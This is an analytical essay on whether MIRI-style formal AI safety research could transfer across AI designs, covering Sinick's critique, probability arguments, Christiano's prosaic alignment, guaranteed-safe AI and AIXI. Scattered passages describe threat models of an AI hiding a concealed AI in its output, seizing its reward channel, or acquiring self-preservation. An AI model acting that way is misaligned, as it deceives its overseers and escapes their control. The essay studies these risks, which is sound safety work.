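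Sinick supposed that his ten billion models had "similar probability of being realized in practice". If he did so because nobody knows enough to prefer one model to another, he was applying the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces the name to John Maynard Keynes, who criticized the principle. For example, if a prize is behind one of three doors and you have no other information, you can reasonably give each door a probability of 1/3.

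Problems arise when the possibilities can reasonably be divided in more than one way. A well-known example, adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less?

- If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2.
- A side of half a foot gives a face of a quarter of a square foot. Faces range up to one square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4.
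- The same cube has a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot. If every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

These are three descriptions of the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one to another. Any other power of the length would also describe the cubes. The thirty-third power gives a probability of roughly one in nine billion, about as small as Sinick's number, for an event that at first seemed to have an even chance.

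In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz works through a version with two-centimetre cubes. He states the principle of indifference as a rule that alternatives similar in a certain respect should get equal probability, and says the tricky part is explaining what counts as similar. For AI designs, that explanation is most of the problem. Counting every program that might qualify as an advanced AI would give far more than ten billion designs, while counting the basic approaches in a textbook might give fewer than fifty.

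People sometimes have to discover the right way to count possibilities, as they did in physics. When two particles are placed at random into two available states, the probability that both end up in the same state depends on the kind of particle. If you can tell the particles apart, there are four arrangements, two of which have both in the same state, so the probability is 1/2. If you can't tell them apart, there are only three arrangements and the probability is 2/3. If they can never share a state, it is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that photons follow the second rule, electrons follow the third, and no known particle follows the first, and that nobody could have worked this out by pure thought. In the dispute with MIRI, this weakens any estimate that comes from counting designs in advance, but it also supports Sinick's view that people learn which possibilities matter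 by experiment.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended the principle by proposing that people with the same knowledge about two versions of a problem should assign the same probabilities in both. This rules out any assignment that changes when somebody redescribes the problem, and sometimes it leaves only one. But this approach requires a precise statement of which descriptions are equivalent, and nobody has one for AI designs.

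Other philosophers think that a person who is completely ignorant should give a range of probabilities, which might run from 0 to 1, instead of an exact one. On that view, if we know nothing about which design people will build, the chance that MIRI's work will be relevant is unknown rather than tiny. This doesn't help MIRI's case much, because its supporters still need a positive reason to expect a decent chance of relevance.

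### What Sinick could answer

Sinick could say that none of this applies to his argument, because he wasn't counting variants. He wrote of "unrelated" models, and suggested that an AI might be like the Chinese economy, a chess program that improves itself, or the agent in the tiling paper. He thought the practical safety problems would be very different in each case, and having many variants of one of these systems wouldn't make it more like the others.

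Sinick meant the economy as a serious comparison. If its goal is to raise GDP, that goal could in principle drift until the economy was optimising for something random. He thought the goal had stayed intact quite well, and increasingly so, and asked why an AI's goal should be harder to preserve. When Yudkowsky objected that small risks would accumulate over a billion changes, Sinick replied that the risks might shrink. If the chance of disaster is 0.01 at the first change, 0.001 at the second, and keeps falling by a factor of ten, the total stays below 2% however many changes follow. China's economy was stagnant for a long time before its growth became dependable, and he expected AI to follow a similar path by default.

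The comparison has a weakness, because people outside the process measure GDP and change policies when it falls, and a country can survive decades of stagnation while they learn. MIRI was concerned about an AI whose builders might not get a second attempt.

The economy and the tiling agent may also be related. For both, staying safe through a long series of changes means keeping the combined risk small. A commenter suggested doing this with a martingale, a tool from probability theory, and Fallenstein worked out what that would involve. Suppose the system has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose also that at every change, its expected score afterwards is at least as high as its current score. Then the probability that it never reaches 0 is at least its current score, so a system that starts at 0.95 has at least a 95% chance of never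 reaching 0. This is because the score can't be higher than 1, so its expected value can't be higher than the probability that it is still above 0.

This is true of an economy, a chess program and a theorem-prover, so its transfer is as high as possible. Fallenstein thought that it mostly restated the problem, because it doesn't tell anyone how to make a system whose score behaves like that. The commenter partly agreed, but thought the restatement suggested new approaches, such as letting an AI take a risk only when it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. Transfer is only the share of the work's value that carries over to other designs, so work with very little value is still worth very little when its transfer is high.

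Sinick also compared unrelated designs to NP-complete problems, a class of hard problems that computer scientists can translate into one another. He said researchers had repeatedly found fast methods that solve one of these problems approximately, or with very high probability, but couldn't carry the methods over to the others and had to deal with each problem separately.

Other commenters found this only partly right. A fast method that always solved one NP-complete problem exactly would solve all of them. Approximate methods transfer less well, because a nearly correct answer to one problem can translate into a useless answer to another. But one commenter knew of a single technique that gave the best approximations then known for a very broad class of these problems. So an exact method can transfer fully between two problems even when an approximate method doesn't transfer at all. If AI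 designs are at all like these problems, whether safety work transfers depends on the particular result as well as on the designs, so we can't conclude much from calling the designs unrelated.

Sinick could also point out that his probabilities were relative to what people knew at the time, specifically those on the forum and "not necessarily AI researchers". So he could answer the objection that AI designs aren't picked at random from ten billion possibilities, because a probability can describe somebody's ignorance.

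But low probabilities that come from ignorance are often easy to overturn. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky gives the example of flipping a coin twenty times and writing down the results. You will then believe in a sequence that you would have given odds of a million to one against a minute earlier. Picking out one of ten billion equally likely designs would take about 33 yes-or-no answers that each halve the list, and the first ten would cut it to around ten million.

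For Sinick, this was a reason to wait until AI research had supplied some of the answers. Someone who thought that it had already supplied several would see no reason to wait. One commenter complained that Sinick had moved from "I don't know" to "neither can you", and the complaint is fair if AI researchers knew things that the forum didn't. (Whether they could really have foreseen the design is a question about the history of AI, and no formula will answer it.)

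Sinick's position holds, however the designs are divided up, if only a tiny fraction of them fit MIRI's assumptions. The figure of one in a hundred above was only an illustration. If the true fraction is one in a billion and half the value carries over, relevance is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

He came close to arguing this directly when he told one commenter that the chance of the research being useful was about as small as the chance that a random conjunctive statement of similar length was true. A conjunctive statement joins several claims with "and", so it is true only if every claim is. If a piece of research depends on five independent assumptions, each with an even chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. If each has a one-in-ten chance, that falls to one in 100,000. It would take ten such assumptions to reach one in ten billion.

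MIRI's assumptions weren't random or independent, though. An AI with an explicit goal is probably more likely than other AIs to build successors on purpose, so multiplying the separate probabilities would make the combination look too unlikely. A result also doesn't always need every assumption in its paper. The Löbian obstacle, for example, requires an agent that chooses its actions by proof, but it doesn't require an explicit goal or self-modification. A critic would probably consider choosing actions by proof the least likely assumption of all, so dropping the others may not help much.

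This seems to merit more attention than the figure of ten billion, because it can be argued from what people know about AI. Sinick compared MIRI to a child psychologist who writes about raising children without ever having interacted with any. The problem with that psychologist's advice is the lack of contact with children, not the number of possible kinds of children. Sinick wanted MIRI to show contact with its own subject by naming a promising research programme for AGI to which its model was relevant.

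### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

A supporter of MIRI could accept that the chance of relevance is tiny and still argue that the research is worthwhile. If AI determines the whole future, 10³⁰ lives might be at stake, and a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving them would save 10²⁰ lives in expectation, far more than any ordinary charity could.

Sinick answered that other interventions were available. If they affect the same future as MIRI's research, the size of the stakes cancels out of the comparison. Suppose MIRI's research has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of securing a good outcome, and training capable people who care about the problem has a 10⁻⁶ chance. Training is then ten thousand times better, whether the future holds ten billion lives or 10³⁰.

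This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it also needs an estimate for the alternatives, which Sinick didn't give. The route from spreading rationality to a safe AI is also long and uncertain. A commenter objected that spreading rationality wasn't what MIRI was best at. Sinick replied that MIRI could work on forecasting, or that its staff could move to the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation that taught reasoning skills. He added that employees can leave an organisation that has nothing cost-effective to do. But a mathematician's next best option may be much less valuable than the best use of somebody else's time, so the cancellation doesn't settle what any particular person should do.

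Yudkowsky didn't want to defend MIRI on these grounds. In 2007 he had coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for a puzzle about arguments of this type. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's wager that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger in an alley claims to have powers from outside the universe and offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. A googolplex has more zeros than there are atoms in the observable universe. Multiplying it by any probability you could honestly give the stranger's claim yields so many expected lives saved that you seem obliged to pay.

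Yudkowsky intended the puzzle as a problem about how to assign probabilities to hypotheses whose stakes can grow much faster than their complexity. He thought the problem arose only for stakes larger than the known universe, so it doesn't explain why spending money on a one-in-ten-billion chance is a mistake. He opposed such spending because people alive now should expect to find plenty of medium-sized chances to affect the future and don't need to chase tiny ones. He also thought critics often misunderstood Pascal's mistake. The wager fails because the probability is low, so enormous stakes don't count against a project.

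In an earlier post, he distinguished between a small contribution to a project and a small chance that the whole route to a good outcome works. When thousands of people contribute to a large project that will either succeed or fail, each additional dollar changes the chance of success by a minute amount. This is true of all large projects and isn't Pascal's wager. If a project costs a hundred million dollars and has a 10% chance of success, the average dollar buys a one-in-a-billion chance of success, which may be an excellent bargain. Pascal's wager applies only when the whole route has a tiny probability and somebody appeals to the payoff to cut off further discussion. Sinick's estimate was about the whole route, so it can't be dismissed by pointing out that every donor's contribution is small.

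Karnofsky largely agreed with Yudkowsky about this, despite disagreeing with him about MIRI. He held that the possibility of a vast benefit neither rules out a charity nor shows that it is a good one, and that a charity working on existential risk needs a strong overall case for its likely impact. He also distrusted multiplying tiny probabilities by vast benefits. Someone who compares a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives with an even chance of saving one could have overestimated the tiny chance or overlooked how helping one person leads to helping others. He expected that further thought would usually uncover more errors favouring the speculative option, narrowing the gap between the two.

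Philosophers have since considered the possibility of such mistakes. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Nick Bostrom's version of the story, in which Pascal gives up his wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. A friend advises Pascal to allow for errors in his own estimates of expected value, and the two consider how far this would help him plan for future muggings.

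A low estimate can also be a mistake, because it is reasonable only if evidence can change it. The "muggle" in the title of Yudkowsky's essay has decided in advance that he could never affect so many lives. When the stranger tears open the sky to prove his powers, the muggle calmly replies that the evidence is still too weak. Sinick's estimate was also low, but he said that news of real progress towards AGI would make him reconsider everything.

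## Could the design that gets built be predicted or chosen?

Sinick thought nobody in 2013 could say how the first AGI would be designed. The people at MIRI's meeting that October made some guesses, which we can now compare with the leading AI systems of 2026, which are large language models. Each relies on a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections engineers adjust by training it on examples. These models first learn to predict text, and the training that follows now relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

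### What people expected in 2013

In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky said neural networks were still around but asked whether they had "lost", and Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then tried to make an exception for deep belief networks, which he considered more transparent and better supported by theory, but Steinhardt called them new branding for neural networks.

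Steinhardt was right, although he was describing the state of his field more than he was forecasting AGI. A neural network had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin the year before.

Muehlhauser's guess of a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" was about half right. Machine learning provided the fastest route to broadly capable systems. Engineers also surround a language model with search tools, stored notes and programs that run its code, which is a kluge of sorts. But a single network performs most of the tasks, including many that would have needed separate algorithms in 2013. Sinick's guess did about equally well. He expected no mathematically defined utility function, and language models don't have one, but he also expected many specialized modules like those of a human brain.

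Yudkowsky was more accurate about how researchers behave than about which methods they would use. He said they find an algorithm that works and only then try to understand it, and if understanding it is too hard, they use it anyway. This describes the history of language models quite well. Yet a few minutes later he said people were now happy to have methods with transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed.

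They also disagreed about how AIs would get their goals. Steinhardt thought people would want AI to do things too complicated to specify by hand, so they would look for other ways to specify them. His example was a program that watches an expert drive and infers how much the driver prefers smooth roads to bumpy or slippery ones. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in thirty years.

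Amodei suggested an AI that explains its output step by step and keeps getting feedback from people. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano and several colleagues published a method for training a neural network on people's choices between pairs of short video clips of its behaviour. Companies later trained language models with versions of this method. Yudkowsky could fairly say that it falls well short of what he asked for, but people were working on the problem within four years. He had also expected commercial AIs to stay "well below human levels of abstraction", which is hard to reconcile with programs that can discuss moral philosophy.

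Experts also failed to foresee developments that were much nearer in time. A report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes how developers can guide a leading system with English sentences, such as an instruction to prefer the answer a wise and peaceful person would give. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the chapter, write that most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier.

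So a well-informed person in 2013 could have given large neural networks a reasonable probability, certainly far more than one in ten billion. But that person would probably not have foreseen that the resulting AI could follow instructions in English, which matters a great deal for making it safe. We also can't fully judge these forecasts yet, because people still dispute whether any existing system is AGI.

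### Christiano's case for working on known methods

In November 2016, Christiano's *Prosaic AI alignment* argued that researchers could already study a plausible design. By "prosaic" AGI he meant an AI that can replicate human behaviour and is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Engineers would apply existing learning methods with much more computing power and data. Prosaic alignment is safety research that assumes AGI will be built this way.

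Christiano gave this possibility a probability of more than 10%. He also thought that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have given the same group of designs 10–20%. That would be at least a billion times the probability in Sinick's example, though for a group of designs instead of one. This claim is easy to make in hindsight, and Christiano didn't cite anyone who made such a forecast in 1990.

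If prosaic AGI is possible, waiting until it is built wouldn't help safety researchers much. By definition, building it would reveal no deep new principle, so they would get experimental data and some technical details but no breakthrough that made their problem easier. Having the AI to study might make them several times more efficient, but Christiano thought it wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

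He also put a limit on the cost of not knowing the details. Suppose that researchers need a completely different safety method for each possible design, and the most likely design has a probability of 25%. A team that knew the answer could spend all its time on the right method. A team that doesn't know can work only on the likeliest design, and will be right a quarter of the time. Knowing the design in advance is therefore worth at most a factor of four. In general, the factor is at most

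1 / (probability of the most likely possibility)

With ten billion equally likely designs, the same expression gives a factor of ten billion, so the formula alone doesn't refute Sinick. Christiano also needed a claim about AI. He thought the details most likely to matter this much were large-scale architectural decisions, and that engineers had far fewer options there. He expected most other details, such as the network's layout and the method for adjusting it, to matter little to the safety proposals of the time.

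He argued that even if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, it would probably use many of the same techniques, so researchers would have to deal with the problems those techniques cause anyway. He also guessed that an hour of safety work would be perhaps ten times more valuable if advanced AI arrived within fifteen years than if it came later, and an early arrival would make it more likely that known methods would be used.

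Much of this has held up. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but Christiano had already listed network architectures among the details he expected to matter little. The leading systems of 2026 otherwise combine ideas known in 2016, including neural networks, text prediction and reinforcement learning, at a much larger scale. A fair criticism is that "no qualitatively new ideas" is vague enough for almost any successful advance to count as a detail afterwards, although an AI that chose its actions by proving theorems would clearly not have counted as prosaic in 2016.

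Christiano was less accurate about training. He expected a superhuman prosaic AI to come from reinforcement learning, because he thought extending other approaches that far would need new ideas. Text prediction went further than this suggests, though developers later added a lot of reinforcement learning. He also estimated that, if prosaic AGI is possible at all, there was a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within ten to twenty years. That range covers 2026 to 2036, so it is too early to judge the estimate.

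In a later discussion of the essay, Christiano and a commenter, TurnTrout, disagreed about how much you can infer about an AI from its training method. TurnTrout argued that a trained AI doesn't aim at reward. Instead, rewards change how the AI thinks, which may give it some other aim. Christiano accepted that training for high reward needn't produce an AI that is trying to get reward, but he said nobody knew how to choose rewards that would make an AI carry out people's wishes. So researchers who correctly predict the architecture and the training method may still not know what goals the AI will have.

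MIRI had also begun to work on this kind of AI. In a research agenda for MIRI, Taylor (2016) set out eight areas of research on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. Solutions had to work on systems much more capable than existing ones, so a method was unsatisfactory if it relied on the AI never discovering a certain fact or thinking of a certain strategy. The agenda was a sensible hedge in case the design MIRI had been studying was not the one that got built.

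MIRI and Christiano still disagreed about how hard the problem was. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought prosaic AI was probably impossible to align, and that a safe AI would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied in his essay that it is very hard to show a problem can't be solved, because you have to rule out every possible solution. If those researchers were right, he wrote, people needed to know soon, because they would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports another reason for his optimism: many problems about algorithms turn out to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible. This is only partly reassuring, since a solution that takes a hundred years may come too late.

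### Is the design now settled?

Many researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. A panel of 24 experienced researchers produced an AAAI report and surveyed 475 others (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current AI models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI (TechSpot, *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*).

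The 76% could include people who think that language models need a better memory, which engineers will add within a few years, as well as people who think that language models are hopeless, so they may not all expect a different architecture. The sample may also be less representative than it looks, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI reports that only 31% of respondents answered the questions on robots and other AIs with bodies, and warns that this group was self-selected.

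The panel also listed what AI systems lacked at the time, including long-term planning, continuous learning, and a structured memory of past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AI has advanced a good deal since the panel finished its work in spring 2025, so the survey is better evidence of how divided the field was than of what systems can't do now.

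Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, is probably the best-known critic of language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI, and that he considers language models a dead end. He repeated this view in a lecture in Paris on 16 September 2026. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) quotes him as calling language models very limited and "not a viable path" (in translation) to human-like intelligence.

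LeCun proposes the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). JEPA builds an internal representation of its surroundings and learns to predict how that representation will change, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next word. JEPA can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, and predict where the tree and the car beside it will be.

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a complete agent that would use such a model. The agent would predict the results of different actions and choose the ones that scored best on a built-in objective. This is a new architecture in the sense used here, because it changes how the AI represents the world, learns and chooses actions. It is also closer than a language model to the agents that MIRI studied in 2013, since it has an explicit objective and searches for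 actions that achieve it. If LeCun is right, MIRI may have had a better picture of the eventual AI than the last few years suggest.

Hybrid models stay closer to existing language models. They replace some of a standard transformer's attention layers with recurrent-style layers. Attention compares each new word with all the earlier ones, so computation grows quickly as the text gets longer. A recurrent layer instead updates a fixed-size summary after each word, which takes less computation but may lose details. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear both used about three recurrent-style layers for every attention layer. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, used a hybrid but returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025.

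A diffusion language model starts with every word hidden, guesses many of the words at once, and fills in the rest over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained one with eight billion parameters and found that it performed about as well as a standard model of similar size. Inception Labs and Google also introduced diffusion models that year, which they promoted mainly for their speed. Nie and colleagues still used a transformer inside their model, but they changed its training task and the order in which it produces text.

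Researchers have also tried letting models reason in hidden states. Many language models reason by writing out intermediate steps that people can read. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) instead fed the network's internal numbers back into it without turning them into words. This did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required a lot of searching, but worse on school mathematics. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model that can run the same group of layers repeatedly before it produces each word, so it can run longer on harder problems.

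The table uses this report's three parts of an architecture to judge how different each alternative is.

| Alternative | Represents the world differently? | Learns differently? | Chooses differently? | New design or variant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of attention and recurrent layers | Slightly: it summarises much of the earlier text | No | No | Variant |
| Diffusion language model | Not much | Yes, by filling in hidden words | Partly: it settles many words at once | Variant, but a more distant one |
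| Reasoning in hidden states | Yes, for the intermediate steps | Partly | Partly: it can reason without words | Variant |
| LeCun's agent with a world model | Yes | Yes | Yes, by searching for low-cost actions | New design |

These judgements depend on what somebody wants to do with the AI. Reasoning in hidden states is a modest change to a familiar network for an engineer, but for a safety researcher who reads a model's written reasoning to look for bad intentions, it could be more disruptive than replacing half the layers. Most of the alternatives in use are variants of the same family, which supports Christiano's view that there are few large-scale options. LeCun's proposal is the main reason to keep the question open.

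### Building the safe design first

Researchers don't have to predict the design if they can influence which one people build. In the June 2013 thread, a commenter told Sinick that safety can't be proven for every approach because not every approach is safe. On this view, failing for most possible AIs is not a flaw in a theorem. Some of those AIs are dangerous, and the theorem may help builders avoid them. Builders can raise the probability, in the earlier formula, of the design they have studied.

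MIRI's leaders had something like this in mind in 2013. They wanted an AI's builders to work on safety "from the ground up", at MIRI or elsewhere. Yudkowsky expected about 10% of the work to go into specifying how the AI should determine what to value. The other 90% would go into building the rest of the AI rigorously enough for that specification to keep working while the AI improved itself. Because this was a plan to build an AGI, a small non-profit would have to finish before everybody else.

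Amodei imagined an AI made of eighty modules stacked like Lego bricks, and asked at what level its builders had to start thinking about its overall goals. Yudkowsky answered, much as he had about Google's vision module, that some parts could be fairly messy, but any part that directly chose policies or changed the AI's own code needed much more care.

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add safety to an AI. Building it in from the start needs the least research but much more persuasion, because the AI's builders have to agree to work differently. This makes the ground-up plan look less purely technical than its supporters tended to suggest.

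Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a team at a non-profit could build a friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI. Yudkowsky said he didn't really think in those terms and that he tried to direct resources at the problem itself. Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for a small team and needed an academic field on the scale of string theory. Yudkowsky would have liked that too, but he couldn't see how everybody could learn to build a friendly AI without somebody learning to build an unfriendly one five years earlier.

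### Fox's objection

Joshua Fox had made the same point in January 2013. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, he and Kaj Sotala argued that a team willing to use imperfect heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) would have a decisive lead over one that insisted on a perfect theory. They concluded that a heuristic AI would probably come first, and that MIRI (the "SI" of the title) should put some effort into making that kind of AI safer.

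According to Fox, people at MIRI had told him that designing for safety forces you to make fundamental decisions about architecture, and that good decisions would also make the AI easier to build, giving their design an advantage. Fox doubted this. He compared their future theory to AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power. Researchers had built toy versions of AIXI, but a practical version of any such theory would need heuristics and compromises, and so would need the same protections as a heuristic AI. The safety proof might also be wrong. A cryptography researcher in the comments knew of a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

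Fox illustrated the choice with numbers. One strategy has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Another has a 40% chance of achieving a method that is itself only 40% likely to keep people safe. The overall probabilities of safety are

- Perfect theory: 0.1 × 1 = 10%
- Heuristic methods: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

He wasn't asking MIRI to give up its theory, and thought that the two kinds of work could go on in parallel.

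Yudkowsky denied that the second calculation described a real option. He had seen many safety ideas that seemed to have a 40% chance of working but had no chance at all. He argued that risks accumulate with each self-modification, so the heuristic strategy's true chance of working was close to zero. He thought people who aimed for 40% would never examine the problem closely enough to discover this, and that they should instead pick a smaller problem that they could solve and know they had solved.

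This is good advice about research, but the conclusion depends on how AI develops. Fox had already accepted that heuristic methods might be useless if the first AGI immediately rewrote itself into something far more powerful. Yudkowsky's calculation doesn't show whether that would happen at once or whether people would have time to keep imperfect AIs under control while they worked on better ones. As a reply in the thread pointed out, this was what the disagreement was about.

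Another commenter proposed several layers of protection, so that one mistake wouldn't be fatal. Yudkowsky conceded that tripwires could help people notice that an approach was failing in time to abandon it. But he objected to using them to find a fault, patch it and carry on, which he expected people to do.

Fox was right that builders who put performance ahead of proof would reach broadly capable AI first. MIRI never built a competing system. But Fox expected AIs like OpenCog, a project that combined many different techniques in one large system with human-like drives, and language models work quite differently. This slightly supports Sinick's view, because safety measures tailored to OpenCog would have needed a lot of changes to work on language models. Yudkowsky's claim about self-modification remains untested, since no AI has yet rewritten itself through a long chain of changes without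 people checking the results.

### Designs chosen for safety today

The idea of choosing a design for its safety has survived MIRI's original plan. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose an approach with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what remains uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
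- A verifier produces a proof, which people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct. The proof may guarantee only that the probability of harm stays below a certain limit.

For the reservoir from the tiling research, the world model would cover rainfall, water levels and the effect of the valve. The specification might require less than a one-in-a-million chance of an overflow each year. The AI that controls the valve could still be an opaque neural network that doesn't reason by proof, because the verifier checks what it does. If the AI proposed a faster replacement, engineers could put it through the same check. This avoids the Löbian obstacle in much the way Steinhardt suggested in 2013, but engineers could never use a controller that the verifier can't check.

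The approach depends heavily on the world model. Muehlhauser noted in October 2013 that engineers can formally verify parts of a program's decision-making but "can't formally verify against the universe". When he brought up Mars rovers as an example of careful engineering, Steinhardt answered that space is a convenient place to work because there isn't much in it. A reservoir is also fairly convenient, but an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company affects people in ways that nobody can yet describe in equations, and "does no serious harm" is much harder to specify than "does not overflow". Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this difficulty and describe a range of options, from no world model to very strong ones, with stronger models giving better guarantees.

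Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple, to develop the necessary tools. The programme has concentrated on well-defined uses such as managing an electricity grid. Nobody has produced a proof of this kind for any of the leading general-purpose systems of 2026. In its chapter on safety, AAAI leaves open whether formal verification is "hopeless in the age of neural networks". Russell, one of the chapter's two chairs, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so even people sympathetic to the approach consider the question open.

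Yoshua Bengio, another co-author and a pioneer of neural networks, has a different proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but has no goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that a new chemical is poisonous, the AI should report a substantial chance that it is poisonous instead of relying on one theory.

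A Scientist AI would also treat what people write as evidence to explain. A language model trained on a politician's speeches learns to produce similar speeches. A Scientist AI would consider why the politician said those things, perhaps because they are true or because they win votes. Bengio and his colleagues hope this will prevent the AI from picking up human aims, such as self-preservation, through imitation.

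This is close to the question-answering system that Steinhardt sketched in 2013. Yudkowsky expected such a system to take too long to build, and he also worried about its answers. He imagined asking an AI how to cure malaria and receiving plans for a protein factory that also contained a small, powerful AI with a harmless label, such as "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei replied that people could ask the AI to predict what would happen with and without the suspicious component, and the difference would expose the hidden AI. This works only if the predictions are honest, as a Scientist AI's are supposed to be.

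Even an honest Scientist AI could become part of an agent. Somebody could repeatedly ask it which action would most likely achieve a goal and have another program carry out the answers. The design would reduce the risk that an AI develops dangerous goals of its own, but people could still supply them.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop the idea. This is a substantial research budget but very small compared with those of the leading AI companies, and none of the leading systems of 2026 is a Scientist AI.

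### Will competitors wait?

A design chosen for safety does little good if someone else builds a dangerous one first. Christiano described this problem in his 2016 essay. If everybody agreed to use only AIs with limits that keep them under control, anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage. If the unrestricted AIs were powerful enough, even a few defectors could quickly overtake the honest majority. He thought people could probably handle this, but with a significant risk of trouble.

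This affects the two modern proposals differently. Proofs are most attractive where customers or regulators already demand strong assurance, as they do for aircraft and power grids. A company that provides proofs may gain business there. In a race to build the most capable general-purpose AI, proofs would mostly cause delay.

Bengio and his colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to also use a Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate was too high. Companies could then keep their existing designs and add a safety check. The check would have to be fast and understand the world at least as well as the agent does, so its builders can't fall too far behind the agent's builders. This differs greatly from the ground-up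 plan and is closer to Steinhardt's idea that enough research lets people add safety later.

Otherwise, developers have to agree to slow down. Karnofsky argued in 2013 that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until everybody was ready. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would understand the danger. By September 2026 Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was calling for a slower race to build the most advanced models. Alliancy reports that LeCun firmly rejected the idea, partly because he doesn't believe that language models can threaten humanity. If he is right, a pause on language models wouldn't cover the more dangerous design. So developers who agree to slow down also have to predict which design matters.

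## Can a theorem about one model of AI hold for other designs?

Forecasts of AI designs have been patchy, and people who wanted to choose the design have had little influence so far. Defenders of formal work must therefore rely on Yudkowsky's main answer to Sinick, that researchers can make progress without having the right design. In the thread under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he pointed out that every new program is unique, yet programmers don't start over each time, because the ideas behind earlier programs generalise. He expected work on friendly AI to go the same way, with people collecting useful ideas and getting better at the subject until they knew enough to use it.

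He argued that ideas can carry over even between very different approaches, since researchers had already applied them across logical AI and decision theory. He said the tiling research would be no less relevant to a planning AI of the kind Karnofsky wanted, and a theorem about an economy that reproduces itself would have interested him for the same reason. He even hoped readers would criticize the draft's architecture, because a list of five key properties it lacked would by itself justify the effort.

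This answer makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a theorem about one design may also be true of another. The second is that people can learn from a theorem that is true of nothing they will ever build. The remark about five missing properties supports only the second claim, and its standard is easy to meet, since almost any precise model will have five important faults. AIXI, Yudkowsky's best example of progress from a wrong model, also has more to do with the second claim.

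### What AIXI taught

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of a perfect agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It drops the programs that contradict its observations so far and weights the rest by length, halving the weight for each extra bit, so it favours simple explanations. It then looks ahead over all possible actions and observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. According to Hutter's summary, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the theory assumes only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution.

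Nobody can build AIXI because no computer can carry out the calculation. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that even finding a policy within a small margin of the best one is undecidable, meaning no program can always do it. They also described a slightly weaker version that a computer can approach in the limit. Its answers eventually settle on a good action, but there is no general way to tell when they have.

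Yudkowsky said AIXI was progress because it let people like him state formally what they didn't like about it. He gave three examples:

- AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head. Its hypotheses are all about programs that send it observations, and in none of them does its own thinking take place inside a machine that an anvil could crush.
- It might seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, since it values the signal and has no interest in why people are sending it.
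- Its goals can refer only to what it senses. It can aim to see a full reservoir on its camera, but it has no way to aim for water in the reservoir.

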